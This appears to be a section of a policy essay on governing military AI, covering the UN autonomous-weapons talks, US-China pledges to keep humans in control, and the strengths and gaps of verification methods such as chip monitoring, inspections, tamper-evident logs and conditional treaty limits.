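The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a result. In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Negotiators drafted a text that would ban autonomous weapons unable to comply with the law of war and set conditions on the rest, such as limits on where and how long they may operate. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to start treaty negotiations. Later that year the United States joined Russia in voting against a General Assembly resolution on the subject.

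The convention's review conference in November 2026 was the last realistic chance to meet Guterres's deadline. Russia held up the opening with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference ended with an agreement to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and reports that the agreement leaves open whether any future rules will be legally binding.

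Countries that want a treaty could write one among themselves, as they did for landmines. That would get around Russia's veto, but Russia would not join, so the treaty would create the kind of one-sided limit that the handicap objection is about. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have just left the landmine treaty because it bound them but not Russia, and they would be unlikely to sign this one.

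Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, are more hopeful. They acknowledge that Washington and Beijing each worry that restraint would help the other, but argue that fear of catastrophe has produced agreements between rivals before. One of their examples is the 1972 convention on biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years, which shows that fear can lead a government to sign a treaty it doesn't keep.

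### American and Chinese promises

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima that November and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022. Russia did not join either statement.

The Lima statement is narrower than the Seoul blueprint, which also called for human control over actions critical to informing a nuclear decision. Under the Lima wording, each side may still use AI to detect an attack or recommend a response, so the person in control could still start a war because of a false alarm. The statement has no means of verification, but it may not need any for its limited purpose, because neither leader would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without him.

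Chinese officials have also warned publicly about losing control of AI. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that drivers can't accelerate confidently if their brakes don't work. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, criticised American military AI and said that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies could lead to a disaster like the one in *The Terminator*. Xi himself raised human control when he visited Washington that September, according to China's account of the talks (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

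Such warnings could be sincere and still serve a diplomatic purpose, since Jiang's was aimed at a rival. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found little about loss of control in what the Chinese military writes for its own officers. Civilian leaders may be more worried about it than the army, or may have more freedom to discuss it. Either way, the fear gives Beijing its own reason to want some limits, and a government is more likely to keep a limit it would want anyway.

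The US and China resumed their AI talks in May 2026. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he left American restrictions on chip exports out of the discussion. Six days later both governments announced that they would set up the warning channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to hold regular talks on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other.

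In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump, when he agreed to the alert system in September, was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government had explained how the agreement would work, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

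As Bessent described it, the promise would forbid almost nothing either army is known to do. President Trump ordered the air campaign against Iran, and officers approved its strikes. A 20-second approval like those Israeli officers described would also involve a human. Even a swarm of drones that chose its own targets might be allowed if a general had launched the operation. The Shenzhen agreement therefore does little to answer the handicap objection, although officials could use it as a starting point for something more precise.

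### What a verifier would have to see

Suppose the United States and China agreed that a person must approve every drone strike. To confirm that China was complying, American inspectors would need to find out:

1. which drones China has, including any it did not declare;
2. whether those drones are able to attack without approval;
3. what software they run, and whether anyone changes it after an inspection;
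4. which setting each drone used in an actual attack;
5. whether the person who approved the attack had the time and information to refuse.

The second step is already difficult. A drone with terminal guidance needs a camera, a processor and software that can follow a vehicle. A drone that finds vehicles on its own needs much the same equipment, so an inspector could examine both and see no difference. The third step is harder because a soldier can load new software in minutes. The fifth requires evidence about what a person knew and thought, which inspecting the drone would not provide.

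Large training runs are much easier to detect than AI running on a drone. Training a leading AI model can take 100,000 specialised chips, which together use about 140 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. That is as much power as a small city uses, and the training often lasts for months. A drone's processor may use 20 watts. Satellites can see the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines needed for training, and only a few companies can make the chips.

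However, detecting a training run does not show what a government will do with the model. A company could train a model for office work, and an army could later adapt it to plan strikes with a tiny fraction of the original computing power. An agreement to limit training could limit how capable each side's AI became, but it would also restrict AI for medicine and business. Armies could still use their existing models however they liked.

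### How the proposed methods would work

Researchers have proposed several ways to check compliance, most of them for training rather than use.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss | Secrets at risk | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip monitoring | Large training runs in declared data centres | Hidden chips; software on weapons | Model designs and customers' data | Some components exist; no agreement has used them |
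| Inspections | Numbers of weapons, and their sensors and radio links | Software changed afterwards | Weapon designs and weaknesses | Used for missiles and chemical weapons |
| Tamper-evident logs | Altered or missing records of attacks | Weapons without a recorder; forged approvals | Tactics and sensor quality | Common in civilian computing, untried between armies |
| Whistleblowers | Secret programmes and orders | Whatever insiders are afraid to report | Anything the person knows | Exposed nuclear and biological programmes |
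| Confidence-building measures | Intentions and accidents, if both sides are honest | Deliberate cheating | Few | Used at sea and for missile tests |

Yonadav Shavit set out a detailed scheme for monitoring chips in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the owner would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, then rerun parts of the recorded training to check whether the fingerprints matched. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips had taken part in a forbidden run, checking 300 of the 100,000 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that had. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about.

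The technology for verifying limits on AI is also unfinished. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways, using features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as inspectors and whistleblowers. They added that many of the necessary technologies did not yet exist or had not been tested against someone determined to cheat.

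Distrust may be as serious an obstacle as engineering. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip maker Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip it sold in China, which Nvidia denied. China would be unlikely to accept monitoring features designed by an American company. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that China is also buying few of the Nvidia chips Washington allows it to buy and is developing its own. So a mutual system would have to cover Chinese chips, perhaps with separate devices that engineers from both countries design and examine.

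Under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. AI inspectors could similarly protect secrets by taking a fingerprint of a drone's software without reading it. If the fingerprint matched a year later, the software was the same at both checks, though someone could have changed it and restored it in between. But the fingerprint would not show what the software did. To find that out, inspectors would have to test or read it, and an army would have good reason to refuse because they might learn how to fool it.

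Inspections also depend on political relations. New START inspectors stopped their visits in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Logs come closest to verifying how weapons are used. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that weapons and their control stations record the evidence for each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. The army would keep the record secret but give an international body a digital fingerprint of it (a cryptographic hash). If another country later alleged a violation, the army could produce the record, and the body could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it. Numbering the records would make a missing one obvious.

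A serious weakness of this method is that a fingerprint proves only that a record has not changed since the army submitted it, not that the record was true. Software could add an operator's approval that nobody gave. An enemy could also use the timing of the fingerprints to work out when attacks took place, unless the army submitted them in batches. Logs would be more reliable evidence against a rogue unit than against a government that had decided to cheat.

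People who know about a violation can fill some of these gaps. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, and defectors gave the West its best information about Soviet biological weapons. A small team could keep a software setting secret in peacetime, but once thousands of drone crews used it in a war, some would talk or be captured along with their drones. Ukrainian intelligence learned about Russia's V2U drone by taking captured ones apart.

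Whistleblowing does not affect both sides equally. American officials who object to a secret programme can go to Congress or a newspaper, and some will, despite the legal risk. Chinese officials face far harsher punishment and have no independent legislature or press to approach. An agreement that relied mainly on whistleblowers would therefore expose American violations more often than Chinese ones, which gives the handicap objection some support.

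Confidence-building measures are modest steps that reduce misunderstanding without proving compliance. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for their warships and aircraft at sea, and their navies met every year to discuss incidents. Rivals could similarly agree on how autonomous ships should signal and how far they should stay from crewed ones. Militaries would give up little they need by accepting such rules, because neither side gains from an accidental collision. The AI incident channel is also a confidence-building measure, but it will help only if the other side answers. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

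### The case from cheating and secrecy

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that broad limits on military AI could be made mutual. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained the general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own government to attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would expose cheating without helping an attacker too much. For AI weapons that level may not exist, because inspecting the software to confirm compliance would also reveal how to defeat the weapon.

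*Dual Use Deception* (2023), a later article by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argues that agreements to limit a technology are hardest when inspectors cannot easily tell its civilian uses from its military ones and when it is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI meets both conditions. Inspectors would have to look inside hospitals, banks and delivery firms to be sure that no army was using their computers.

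An honest government that cannot detect cheating may therefore keep a limit alone without knowing it, as the United States did with biological weapons. If it wrongly suspects cheating, it may abandon a limit that both sides were keeping. A democracy is also likely to comply more fully than an autocracy with a limit it signs, because its courts and legislators can see at least some of what its army does.

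In 1988 Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, told senators that imperfect verification was good enough if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond. Whether verification of AI limits meets this standard depends on how long the response takes. Suppose a rival switches its drones to full autonomy on the first day of a war. If the other side discovers this two days later and needs one more day to switch its own drones, it fights at a disadvantage for three days. If it had never built the software, switching might take a year. A three-day disadvantage would matter little in a long war like Ukraine's, but it could decide a surprise attack on a fleet.

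### Limits that lapse if a rival defects

A country can prepare for cheating by making its own limit conditional. The United States, Britain and France tried this in 1936, when they agreed that new battleships would carry guns no larger than 14 inches and displace no more than 35,000 tons. An "escalator" clause in the treaty relaxed these limits if an outsider did not accept them. Japan refused to join, so the gun limit rose to 16 inches in 1937, and the three countries raised the displacement limit to 45,000 tons the next year.

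The clause worked partly because American designers had prepared for it by planning the battleship *North Carolina* so that turrets with 16-inch guns could replace the original ones. The navy made the change before construction began. But the clause also depended on the other navies knowing what Japan was doing. Japan was secretly building battleships of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, and it hid their true size for years. Because the Western navies did not know about these ships, they did not escalate far enough to match them.

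A similar clause for AI could require human approval for every attack until a rival fielded weapons that attacked people without it. The United States would then keep the limit in peacetime without having to keep it alone in a long war. A president who wanted to drop the limit should not decide alone whether the rival had fielded such weapons. Requiring a finding by the intelligence agencies and the agreement of a congressional committee would make a false claim harder. The response should also match the violation. A Chinese weapon that attacked ships autonomously would be a reason to relax the rule for naval combat, but not for air strikes on cities.

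To respond quickly under a conditional limit, a country has to build and test the forbidden software in advance, but a rival that discovers the software may conclude that the country never meant to keep its promise. Removing the capability would be more convincing. It would be what Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes a threat very difficult or impossible to carry out. But the country could not then restore the capability in three days.

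### Reciprocal declarations

Two governments can also make the same promise without a treaty, each on the understanding that the other will too. There is a precedent in gas warfare. Many countries that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol reserved the right to use poison gas against an enemy that used it first. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks, and none of them used gas in battle against the others. Fear of retaliation was one reason, though gas was also awkward for armies on the move to use.

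This kind of restraint would probably be weaker for AI. Soldiers and civilians dreaded gas, so the threat of retaliation with it was frightening. An army that gains from letting drones choose their targets may not be much deterred if its enemy threatens to do the same. Reciprocal promises should work better where each side fears any use of the AI, as with systems that could launch nuclear weapons, or where both want to avoid accidents.

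Governments could make the declarations more useful by adding detail. The Pentagon could offer to publish a shortened version of its annual report to Congress on autonomous weapons if China published an equivalent list. The exchange would not expose software, and if a weapon missing from the list were later used in combat, that would be evidence of bad faith. China might still refuse, because it has much less experience publishing information about its forces.

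### Limits on uses at home

Some limits do not need a rival's agreement. Suppose a democracy banned autonomous weapons from firing on its own citizens, as Forethought proposes, or required several officials to approve any domestic deployment of armed robots. China would gain almost nothing by refusing to do the same. In the simple game between two states, a democracy that kept either limit alone would lose almost nothing.

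Verification also becomes much easier, because the inspectors work for the same country as the people they are checking. Judges, congressional staff and auditors can hold security clearances, read software and logs that no government would show a foreigner, and return without notice to see whether anyone has changed them. A president could still obstruct them or dismiss the auditors, as the recent history of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board suggests. That is a reason for Congress to give the inspectors a firm legal right to the records, which it can do without China's consent.

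Domestic and foreign uses of AI are not completely separate. The army may want the same drones for both, and a geofence that kept them from firing inside the United States could fail, or an enemy could tamper with it. Engineers would have to test it under jamming and give commanders a reliable way to lift it during an invasion. Surveillance is harder to separate because foreign spies and hackers also operate inside the country.
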